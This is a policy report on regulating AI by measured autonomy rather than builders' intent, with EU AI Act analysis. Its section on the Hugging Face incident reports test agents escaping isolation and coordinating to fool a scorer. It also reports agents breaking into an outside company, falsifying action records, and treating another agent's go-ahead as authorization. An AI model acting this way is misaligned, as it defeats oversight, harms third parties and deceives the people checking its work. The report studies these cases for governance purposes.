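# Regulating Measured AI Autonomy Instead of Builders' Intentions

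## What does it mean to regulate autonomy instead of intent?

Many rules about artificial intelligence (AI) and computer misuse are intent-keyed, meaning that they apply because of something a person meant, knew or wrote down, such as the purpose a company declared for its product, what an engineer set out to build, or the result a user wanted. An autonomy-keyed rule applies because of what the software does, in particular how far it acts without a person directing or approving it. The case for autonomy-keyed rules starts from a worry that software built around a language model can become an accidental agent, which is a system that begins to pursue a goal over several steps although nobody planned for it to do so.

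A hypothetical office assistant shows how the two approaches differ. A small firm buys a program that reads incoming mail, looks up suppliers in a database and drafts replies. The vendor's manual describes it as a drafting aid. Later the office manager connects it to the firm's bank account so that it can prepare payments, which a clerk releases with a click. After many such clicks, the manager switches off the confirmation step. A message then arrives with new bank details for a supplier. The assistant updates the database, finds an open invoice and sends the money to the new account.

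A rule for AI software could cover systems that are meant, according to the provider's documents, to make payments without human approval, or it could cover systems that actually do so.

| What the manual describes | Who releases a payment | Rule keyed to declared purpose | Rule keyed to autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drafting aid | A clerk, each time | Not covered | Not covered |
| A drafting aid | Nobody | Not covered | Covered |
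| An autonomous payments agent | A clerk, each time | Covered | Not covered |

The firm has moved from the top row to the middle one, which changes how it is treated only under the autonomy rule. In the bottom row, the purpose rule covers a system because of its exaggerated label, even though a clerk still checks every transfer.

### Models, systems and the agent loop

The two rules also apply to different things. The manual describes the product as the vendor shipped it, while the payments come from a system the firm assembled afterwards.

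An AI model is the trained network alone. A language model takes in and produces text, and it cannot make a payment by itself. An AI system is one or more models together with the software, tools, memory and permissions through which people use them. The scaffold is the software around the model that turns its text into action. It feeds the model inputs, runs its tool calls and controls when it is called again.

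In the office assistant, the scaffold gives the model the supplier's message and a list of available tools. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a database query, the scaffold runs the query, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The next output may be a payment order with an amount and an account number, which the scaffold carries out in the same way. This cycle of observing, choosing an action and carrying it out is called the agent loop. It ends when the model answers without calling a tool or when the scaffold reaches a limit that a programmer set.

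*Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal study of agentic AI, locates autonomy at one point in this cycle, where no human confirms the model's text before the function call is executed. The clerk's click had provided that confirmation, and the manager removed it without changing the model or the manual. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue more generally in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its environment and the tools people build onto it.

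The term "AI agent" is too loosely defined to serve as the basis for a rule. This report uses it to mean an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting on its surroundings with limited human direction. But Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition, and even leading companies differ. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. According to Nannini and colleagues' *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), EU law has no formal definition either, though agents fall within its definition of an AI system. It is also hard to say where a system ends once agents start other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal definition that expressly includes an agent created by another agent and a system composed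 of several agents acting together.

### Autonomy, agency, generality and capability

Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. The human user keeps goal autonomy, the power to decide what to aim at, while the system gets solution autonomy, the power to choose the means. Somebody at the firm wanted suppliers paid, and the assistant chose to do that by overwriting the account number.

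*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without user involvement. This suits the paper's purpose of helping developers choose a level of autonomy, but in a rule aimed at unplanned behavior, the word "designed" would make the rule depend on the builder's intent again. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a more suitable definition, treating autonomy as a property of a deployment that is shaped by the model's behavior, the product's design and the user's oversight habits. In Anthropic's data on its programming agent, Claude Code, newer users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions behind them. Part of that increase may come from people changing a default setting they disliked, but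 either way, users made the same product more autonomous.

Agency is how far a system behaves as if it were pursuing goals of its own, including whether it persists when something obstructs it. It is easy to confuse with capability, which is how well a system can do a task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, pulled the two apart with a ratio:

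goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score at full use of its abilities − random score)

The researchers estimated the "full use" score by testing each sub-skill separately, for instance measuring a block before building a tower from several. If random moves score 10 points, and a model scores 40 when its abilities would allow 50, it has gained 30 of the 40 points available above random, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A much weaker model that could score at most 20, and does, gets the full goal-directedness score of 1. In a separate test, the researchers made a tower fall partway through building and recorded whether the model tried again. Most of the models they tested, which date from spring 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness even on these small tasks.

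Systems commonly have autonomy without much agency. Feng and colleagues give the example of a program that can only call a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing large numbers of sums without user supervision. They define "agency" somewhat differently, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools a system has, but the example fits either definition. They contrast this program with an agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback before continuing.

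Generality, the range of tasks a system can do well, also varies separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems on scales from 0 to 5. A Waymo self-driving car got 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, since it drives without human control but does nothing else. ChatGPT-3.5, used only for chat, got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, had complete mastery of its game and the lowest generality of the four. These scores are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, but the ordering is hard to dispute, and it means that a rule about one of these properties cannot replace a rule about another.

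### Triggers, duties and three senses of intent

A rule has a trigger, which is the fact that brings a system or person under it, and a duty, which is what the rule requires. In the rule "Whoever runs a system that sends payments without approval must keep a record of every payment", the trigger is the system's autonomy and the duty is record-keeping. A legislator could keep the trigger but require a license or insurance instead, or ban such systems.

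The distinction between a rule's trigger and its duty matters because a rule can impose a duty that concerns autonomy but still apply only when the builder had a certain intent. The European Union's AI Act partly works this way. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, but whether a system is high-risk depends in part on the use its provider intended. The distinction also clarifies which part of a rule an objection applies to. Anthropic, which sells agents and so has a stake, argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. This is an argument against one duty, and a regulator could accept it and still use autonomy as the trigger for another.

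"Intent" in a trigger can mean at least three things, and the office assistant has a different answer for each.

Intent may mean a product's declared purpose, which is easy to check because it is written down in manuals, contracts and advertising. EU product and AI law calls this the intended purpose. The assistant's intended purpose is drafting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the law has not settled whether a provider's own description is enough to keep an agent out of the high-risk class. Under draft European Commission guidelines, a disclaimer alone would have no effect where the provider's other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

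Intent may instead mean the behavior the builder was trying to produce. This can differ from the declared purpose, since a vendor may build a tool to make payments but advertise it only for drafting. The evidence is in design documents and internal messages that outsiders rarely see. The assistant's intent is also harder to establish because two parties built it. The vendor wanted a drafting tool, and the office manager, who added the bank connection, wanted fewer clicks.

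In criminal law and parts of civil law, intent is a mental state that a court must find before it can hold someone guilty or liable. The criminal version is called mens rea, or a "guilty mind" in the wording of Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that UK law often decides liability by what a person expected, knew or intended when they acted. The office manager knew that payments would go out unchecked, but she did not know that the assistant would accept a changed account number from an email, and she did not want it to. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) hold that present AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, and they warn that rules under which liability depends on intention might therefore shield the use of such programs from liability. Their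 examples include copyright, where "willful" infringement carries statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work and a language model cannot be willful.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case for an autonomy trigger runs as follows.

1. A system can come to behave as an agent although nobody who built or assembled it meant it to. *(Disputed.)*
2. A rule whose trigger is somebody's purpose or state of mind does not apply to behavior that nobody had in mind. *(Disputed.)*
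3. Unplanned agents can do the same kinds of harm as planned ones, so the law should cover both. *(Not seriously disputed.)*
4. The trigger should therefore be a fact that an outsider can observe without knowing anyone's plans. *(Follows if 1 to 3 hold.)*
5. How far a system acts without human direction or approval is such a fact. *(Disputed.)*

The view of Feng and colleagues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision counts against premise 1. Developers can keep even a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy by making it consult the user. But being able to choose a level doesn't mean that everyone who connects a model to a bank account chooses one knowingly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained only to reproduce the patterns of human text is not goal-directed, and that developers typically make it so afterwards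 by training it to follow instructions and earn good ratings from people. If that is right, somebody at the company that made the model intended a degree of agency, but a firm that adds tools years later inherits the result without having asked for it.

Ayres and Balkin disagree with Premise 2. Courts have long had to judge people whose minds they cannot read, and corporations, which have no minds. They either ascribe intentions, as when tort law treats a person who knows that a result is substantially certain as having desired it, or hold everyone to an objective standard such as reasonable care, whatever they actually meant. Ayres and Balkin would extend both methods to AI, so that a court would presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions and would hold the people behind it to a standard of care. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, likewise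 propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional. Reed and colleagues emphasize the difficulty that liability for agents and machines usually depends on what a person could foresee, and solution autonomy makes an agent's actions harder to foresee. Premise 2 therefore holds for rules about declared purposes and actual states of mind, but it is much weaker against negligence law, which does not require a plan.

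The doubt about premise 5 concerns measurement. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behavior or from a model's internal states. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) disagrees and offers a formal measure built on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This dispute over agency is a good reason to keep agency out of the trigger. Autonomy looks easier to measure, since one can check a payment log for a clerk's approval, but the result depends on what the observer can see. Anthropic concedes that a system which appears to run by itself in the company's data may have a human reviewer further down the line whom the company cannot see. The firm that runs the system could quickly check whether there is a reviewer, but the model's maker might never be able to.

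Advocates of an autonomy trigger want to conclude that autonomy is the best trigger, but even if all five steps hold, they show only that it is an eligible one. Capability, the money a system controls and the damage it has done are also observable. Arbel and colleagues' *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that law will need to govern the behavior of AI agents directly, whatever their metaphysical properties. This supports looking at conduct but does not by itself favor autonomy over other facts about conduct.

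Four kinds of rule put the idea into practice. A cap on autonomy combined with generality would forbid systems that are high in both, or allow them only under license. A human approval rule would require a system to stop before consequential actions until a person approves. A run budget would limit the steps, time, computation, money and permissions a system may use before it must stop or a person renews the budget. Whole-system testing would have examiners assess the model together with its scaffold, tools, memory and permissions, in the form people actually use.

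## Can a system become an agent without anyone intending it?

Researchers were arguing about whether advanced AI would have to consist of agents well before language models could use tools. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the fullest case that it would not. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a model called comprehensive AI services. A service delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources, in bounded time. For example, a translation program takes a page of French, returns a page of English and stops. Drexler contrasted services with agents that pursue open-ended goals for as long as they run.

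In this model, a large enough collection of services could cover almost any task, so general intelligence doesn't have to be in one machine. Since developing a new service is itself a task, the collection could also develop services it lacks. Agents remain possible, but Drexler treats them as one class of product among others. If that is right, an agent normally exists because someone decided to make one, and accidental agents should be rare.

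Drexler expected that people could do without general agents, for several reasons. Customers pay to have tasks done, and he saw no compelling value that a general agent could provide and a collection of services could not. Many specialized tools could speed up AI research without any system modifying itself. Developers who optimize a service for a bounded task tend to cut whatever doesn't help with it, including long-range plans and extra use of resources, because these cost money. He also thought competition would give companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

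Critics replied that people would want agents anyway. Gwern Branwen, in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, pointed to tasks such as high-frequency trading, where people are too slow to approve each step and the customer wants the profit rather than the advice. A trading program could remain a service if people chose the strategy and the program did all its learning beforehand, then only reacted to price patterns. But such arrangements may not last. In chess, for example, teams of a person and a program did well for about a decade, until the person became mostly a liability. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, expected modular systems to be very uncompetitive if people had to be able to understand what each part did and how the parts fitted together.

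Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), which is largely sympathetic to Drexler, makes the economic argument more simply. A program that writes plans for a person to review is less effective than one that carries them out, so there will be pressure to build the second kind. Alexander also asks how far anyone can separate agency from thinking. People constantly decide what to look at, which book to read and whose advice to seek, and an AI system that makes such choices for itself may eventually outperform one that doesn't.

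These arguments mostly predict planned agents, which a company builds because they work or sell better. Events have favored the critics on that point. AI companies now sell agents as products, and Drexler himself thought after the release of GPT-4 that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them.

This debate includes much less discussion of the possibility that a system becomes an agent by accident. Alexander raises it in half a sentence, suggesting that training a general reasoner by letting it practice in simulated worlds might produce agent-like drives, and that designers might let this happen because "they don't realize it is agentic". A doctoral student working on the incentives of AI systems commented under the review that unintended agency was "an extremely important hypothetical (only)". Drexler also left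 the question open, and his report lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behavior as a matter for further study.

### Four services and a scheduler

An agent could also arise without any new training, when someone connects services that already exist. Suppose a small theater subscribes to four services from four vendors:

- a planner, which takes a description of a situation and returns a list of suggested steps;
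- a search service, which takes a query and returns results;
- a memory store, which saves text and returns it on request;
- an execution service, which carries out one specified action, such as sending an email or changing a price, and reports the result.

Each service does its job and stops, as Drexler's definition requires. A box-office clerk uses them by hand. She types "Fill the hall on Friday, 60 of 200 seats sold" into the planner, checks what other theaters charge, picks a suggestion, has the execution service carry it out and saves a note of what happened. If there is an agent here, it is the clerk, who keeps the aim in mind, judges the results and chooses the next step.

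After a few weeks she tires of copying text between windows and installs a scheduler. Every hour, it gives the contents of the memory store to the planner, sends the planner's top suggestion to the search or execution service, and saves the outcome in the memory store. The next three hours might go like this:

1. The planner receives the aim and the sales figure and suggests an email to past customers. The execution service sends it, and the memory store records 12 more seats sold.
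2. The planner receives the aim, the new total of 72 and the note about the email. It suggests cutting the ticket price from $12 to $6. The execution service refuses, because any price under $10 needs the manager's approval, and the memory store records the refusal.
3. The planner receives all of this and suggests a two-for-one voucher, which also brings the price down to $6 a seat. The manager set no minimum for vouchers, so the execution service issues it.

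The system became autonomous when the clerk installed the scheduler, since from then on nobody chose or approved the steps. But the first hour would have looked the same if the scheduler had been working through a fixed list. Goal pursuit began in the second hour, when the result of one action first affected the choice of the next, and became obvious in the third, when the system got around a refusal. The memory store was as necessary as the scheduler. Without it, the planner would have received the clerk's original sentence every hour, and the system would have sent the theater's customers the same email all week.

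The goal is the sentence the clerk wrote. The clerk wrote it as a question for one afternoon, but it became a standing instruction because the scheduler kept passing it back to the planner. Each service call is still bounded in time and resources, but the series of calls has no end, so the limits in Drexler's definition hold for each call but not for the system as a whole.

Nobody knew what the whole system was doing. The search vendor saw only queries, and the execution vendor saw only commands. The planner's vendor could have worked it out from the hourly requests if anyone there had read them. The manager knew about the price limit and assumed it worked. The clerk knew the steps would now repeat without her, but she thought of the scheduler as a way to save typing. The voucher would have surprised her, although anyone who drew a diagram of the connections could have predicted something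 like it.

### Can a whole have agency that its parts lack?

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, make the general argument that a system can become an agent without anyone intending it. They define a system as having "functional agency" if it can generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when those relations change. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because its response to temperature is fixed. A language model alone qualifies only weakly, since on their account it works from correlations instead of a model of what its actions do, and adapts only to what is in its current context. Tools, stored memory and contact with other agents can make up for these gaps, so the whole system can have more functional agency than any of its parts. In the theater, the planner proposed the actions, but it could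 adapt only because the memory store kept a record of what had happened.

In the smallest example, one agent breaks up a task and hands part of it to another. Each agent alone has only solution autonomy, but the pair also has some goal autonomy, because one agent sets the other's goal. As the chain of delegation gets longer, the original human request constrains each new subgoal less.

The paper reports no experiments, and it draws many of its mechanisms from psychology and neuroscience, including research on how infants learn. It also states that emergent abilities do not appear automatically and that designers have to provide the properties they depend on. This limits the claim that a system can become an agent by accident but does not refute it, since the theater's clerk provided everything the loop needed and her only aim was convenience. Drexler disputes the stronger claim that a system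 of services would amount to a single agent that maximizes one consistent goal. The theater's system is far from being such an agent, but it can still give away half the ticket revenue by pursuing a narrow goal for a week.

Unlike the clerk, Szeider (2025) made no request of the models he tested in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*. He put six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google into a loop in which each cycle's output became the next cycle's input, and gave them a memory store and a way to message a human operator. The prompt told them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for 18 runs in all.

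In every run, the agent found something to do. In seven runs it set up a project and worked on it over several cycles. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, designed a new variant of an ant-colony algorithm, wrote a simulation that it could not run, and then found four bugs by tracing through the code. In four runs the agents experimented on their own behavior, for example by trying to predict their next action, and in the remaining seven they wrote philosophical reflections on their own nature. The choice of activity depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophical reflections in all three of its runs.

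Szeider also recorded that no agent asked for more capabilities, tried to continue beyond the end of its session, or complained about the limits of its tools. The lack of requests is informative because every agent could have sent the operator a message. The lack of escape attempts is weaker evidence, since the agents had no tools that acted outside the experiment and the runs were short. The prompt also described the model as an "autonomous, task-free agent" and told it to choose what to explore, so someone had asked for agent-like behavior. The experiment suggests that a model in a loop will readily choose an aim when invited to, but it doesn't show whether the model would do so inside software that presents it as a mail sorter.

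### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of them found ways around both restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited three outside investigators, two from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

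*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of these supposedly isolated agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

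An agent with an impossible task could pass only by fooling the automated scorer, and a method that worked for one agent would work for many, so the agents worked together. One began coordinating the others and, while it was active, issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but would produce information for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

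Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. OpenAI emphasizes the agents' search for solutions online more, calling it a primary driver. But it also reports that most agents already had the correct answer and kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

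The message count, which comes from a copy of the board itself, is more secure than the finding on motive, which depends on interpreting the agents' written reasoning. The outside investigators had six days on site, and OpenAI set the scope of their work and could redact non-public information. They found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent had falsified the record of its actions, although only on a small scale. They had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. As Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) pointed out, they could not entirely rule out that it had deceived them.

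OpenAI had built every one of these systems as an agent and had given it a goal, tools and, in the runs that mattered most, a very large amount of reasoning effort. But nobody had planned for agents with separate tasks to collaborate, or for what the collaboration led to. OpenAI's technical report describes the models' actions as unintended and as a byproduct of their attempts to solve the tests. OpenAI lets agents delegate work to one another in some of its training, and it believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from that training. The outside investigators did not examine this explanation because the origins of the behavior in training were outside their scope.

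The incident therefore gives only limited support to the claim that a system can become an agent without anyone intending it. It is stronger evidence about groups of agents. For several days, the agents on the board pursued an aim that no person had set for them, a general method of fooling the scorer. They divided up the work and set up a new board after OpenAI's repairs wiped out an earlier one. The subgoals that Miehling and colleagues describe also appeared. One agent noted in its reasoning that its task did not extend to attacking an outside company, and it paused. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorization and continued.

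Still, the group was far from a single well-organized agent. Its members got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The surrounding software also made a large difference. In later tests, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the scaffold and instructions of its public ChatGPT product.

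### Four kinds of agent, by what people planned or could foresee

A rule-maker worried about accidental agents needs to separate four cases, because the evidence for them is very uneven.

Planned agents need little proof. Companies advertise them, and each of OpenAI's test agents was one.

There is also good evidence for agency that was foreseeable but unplanned, although the most detailed evidence comes from one company's test environment. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says the leaders handling the response did not yet understand the board's significance. By the time the tests resumed on July 7, more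 unauthorized collaboration was foreseeable, even if its scale was not. The theater also belongs in this category, as do three known routes to more agency: models starting subagents, models learning to pursue goals in training, and users switching off approval steps.

Unforeseeable agency is harder to demonstrate. Cotra (2026) explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that one of the outside investigators was surprised by what she found, but an expert's surprise does not show that nobody could have foreseen it. Drexler had flagged emergent agent-like behavior as an open problem seven years earlier. Once researchers have described a type of failure, the unforeseeable part is mainly how it happens. In July, it happened through software flaws that were unknown until the agents found them. How much this matters for liability is a separate legal question.

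It is clear how an agent could arise from parts supplied by several parties, but hardly any cases have been documented. The theater example is invented, and Miehling and colleagues argue from theory. The agents in the July incident used other companies' services, but they all ran on one company's models in its own test environment. Agents assembled from several parties' parts may also be harder to detect. OpenAI could reconstruct most of the July incident because it had the agents' transcripts and a copy of the board. In the theater example, the records would be spread across four vendors. The planner's vendor would be best placed to notice the loop, but it would have little reason to read a small customer's hourly requests.

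## Which AI rules depend on the builder's purpose, and what do they miss?

Most requirements in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system usually counts as high-risk because of the use its provider intends for it. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority for non-private purposes.

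The Act's strictest requirements would never have applied to the theater's ticket-selling system, because the Act does not treat selling tickets as a high-risk use. It does treat recruitment as one, so a recruitment case shows more of how the law works. Suppose a freight company buys an AI assistant for handling documents. The office manager connects it to the company's general mailbox and the managers' calendars, and asks it to summarize incoming mail and arrange requested meetings. It runs every hour and keeps notes on its actions. Then the company advertises for a driver, and 90 applications arrive in the mailbox, but the managers have only 12 free slots. The assistant compares the applicants, invites the 12 it rates highest and tells the others that no appointments are left. It is now selecting job candidates, although nobody at the vendor or the company planned that.

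### An accidental recruiter under the AI Act

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, but its high-risk rules apply only to AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines. The current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions or content. The word "designed" excludes very little, even though it looks like a test of intent, because the definition sets no minimum level of autonomy. The system's objectives may also be "explicit or implicit", so no one needs to have set them. The assistant already met this definition when it only summarized documents, and it still met it after becoming an agent.

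The Act's scope rules exclude some accidental agents from the start. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on systems that are not yet on the market, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a company's own tests, and such agents may fall outside the Act if the company has not released them. Article 2(10) also exempts private individuals from a deployer's duties when they run an agent for purely personal purposes.

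The freight company's assistant has no such exemption, so its treatment depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, promotional and sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The vendor writes all of these, and none describes what the assistant now does in the company's mailbox.

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, or safety components of them, if product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers systems intended for the uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas, including education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex III lists selecting job applicants, but the vendor sold a document assistant, so whether the system counts as high-risk depends on how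 the vendor described it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. This would apply particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A vendor that advertised the assistant for every department would therefore have sold a high-risk system from the start. To avoid that classification, the vendor would have to exclude recruitment clearly and concretely in all its materials.

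The consultation on these guidelines closed in July 2026, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by November 20, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even the final version will not bind anyone, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

This classification does not depend on autonomy. The draft treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems under Article 14 of the Act, not as a reason to exempt them from the class. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that the main consideration for hiring tools is how much the system actually influences the decision, even if a person formally makes it. If the office manager had to approve each invitation, the assistant would have much less autonomy but the same legal status.

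Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A system that summarizes job applications for a manager to read might qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that performs profiling, which means automatically evaluating people's personal characteristics, and ranking job applicants very probably counts as profiling. This is one of the few places where classification depends on what a system does, but it applies only to systems already on the list, and whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose.

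If the vendor did exclude recruitment properly, the freight company could have a provider's duties instead. Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on these duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from an industry body, gives a similar example, in which someone connects a document summarizer to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. The office manager asked only for summaries and appointments. If she had asked for the 12 best applicants, the company would have become the provider of a high-risk system, probably without knowing it.

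| What the vendor's materials cover | How the selection began | Who has a provider's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any office work, with no consistent exclusions | Either way | The vendor, under the draft guidelines |
| Other uses only, with recruitment clearly excluded | The office manager asked for the best applicants | The freight company |
| Other uses only, with recruitment clearly excluded | The assistant started it while filling the calendar | Probably nobody, at least at first |

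In the bottom row, the assistant's behavior changed although nobody changed its purpose. A regulator could argue that the company adopted the new purpose once someone noticed the rankings and let them continue. The rule would then cover the assistant from the day of discovery, but the company would have a reason to avoid checking for such changes.

Article 25(1) also applies when someone makes a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines partly as a change the provider did not foresee or plan when it first assessed the system. The lack of a plan therefore helps trigger the duty. But the modification rule covers only systems that are already high-risk, so it cannot make the assistant high-risk.

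A company that becomes a provider in this way may struggle to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help by sharing technical documentation and known limitations and by giving access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use. The exclusion that keeps the vendor out of the high-risk class therefore also frees it from helping the freight company.

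These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for products and their safety components. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030. It is unclear whether connecting an old system to a mailbox and a calendar would count as a change in its design.

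### Are agents already covered?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. In its account, lawmakers regulated systems instead of architectures so that they would not have to revise the definition whenever the technology changed. The important facts about an agent are the field it works in, the actions it takes on the outside world and whose rights those actions affect.

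The European Commission takes a similar view. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents, although it describes the Commission's thinking about them as "only preliminary". It adds that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when regulators designate it as posing systemic risk, a status that can also follow from the amount of computation used in training. The Act therefore contains an autonomy criterion, but it applies to the underlying model, not to the system the freight company put together.

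Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems, but object that an agent can still avoid the Act's main obligations because it need not be high-risk. They argue that the Act relies on three unstated assumptions: a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company has a clear role. All three are less reliable for agents. The model's maker has the most technical knowledge but cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular set of tools and permissions, while the deployer knows the setting but has less expertise. They conclude that policymakers need to change their approach soon.

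*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. It proposes technical standards that address agents explicitly and guidance from the Commission's AI Office. Both would change what companies have to do once they are under the Act's rules, but neither would replace intended purpose as the trigger for those rules.

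The two sides are closer than they appear. *AI Agents Under EU Law* itself concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to start with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. For the freight company, such an inventory might have shown that job applicants write to the general mailbox, which the vendor's statement of purpose could not show. But it would have listed the assistant's actions as "sends email" and "books appointments", with no mention of selecting anyone.

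The same paper also cites Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which may apply to the assistant. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It applies even if no one meant to automate the decision, but not if a person genuinely makes it. EU law therefore already has a rule triggered by something close to autonomy, although it covers only decisions about individuals.

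Agents also escape the high-risk rules because Annex III is a list of fields, and many consequential actions fall outside all of them. The office assistant that sent a payment to a fraudster would not be high-risk even if its vendor had openly sold it as an autonomous payments agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies a finance agent as high-risk when it assesses people's creditworthiness. Annex III also doesn't cover a case that Gardhouse and Oueslati describe, in which an agent wrote and published an attack on a software volunteer in February 2026 after he had rejected its contribution.

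If lawmakers replaced "intended use" with "actual use", the Act would cover the freight company's assistant but not these two agents. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the fields already listed. To cover the two agents, lawmakers would have to amend the Act itself, either by adding fields or by adopting a trigger that doesn't depend on the field.

### Levels of autonomy that the manufacturer assigns

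An autonomy rule can also end up depending on the builder's intent, as happened with cars. The J3016 standard from SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving features into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. At Level 4, nobody needs to take over as long as the car stays within its conditions.

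Under the 2021 edition of J3016, manufacturers assign a driving automation level according to their design intent rather than by measuring autonomy. This is partly for a practical reason, as no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. The level also tells drivers their role. A feature designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 under the standard even while a test driver supervises a prototype.

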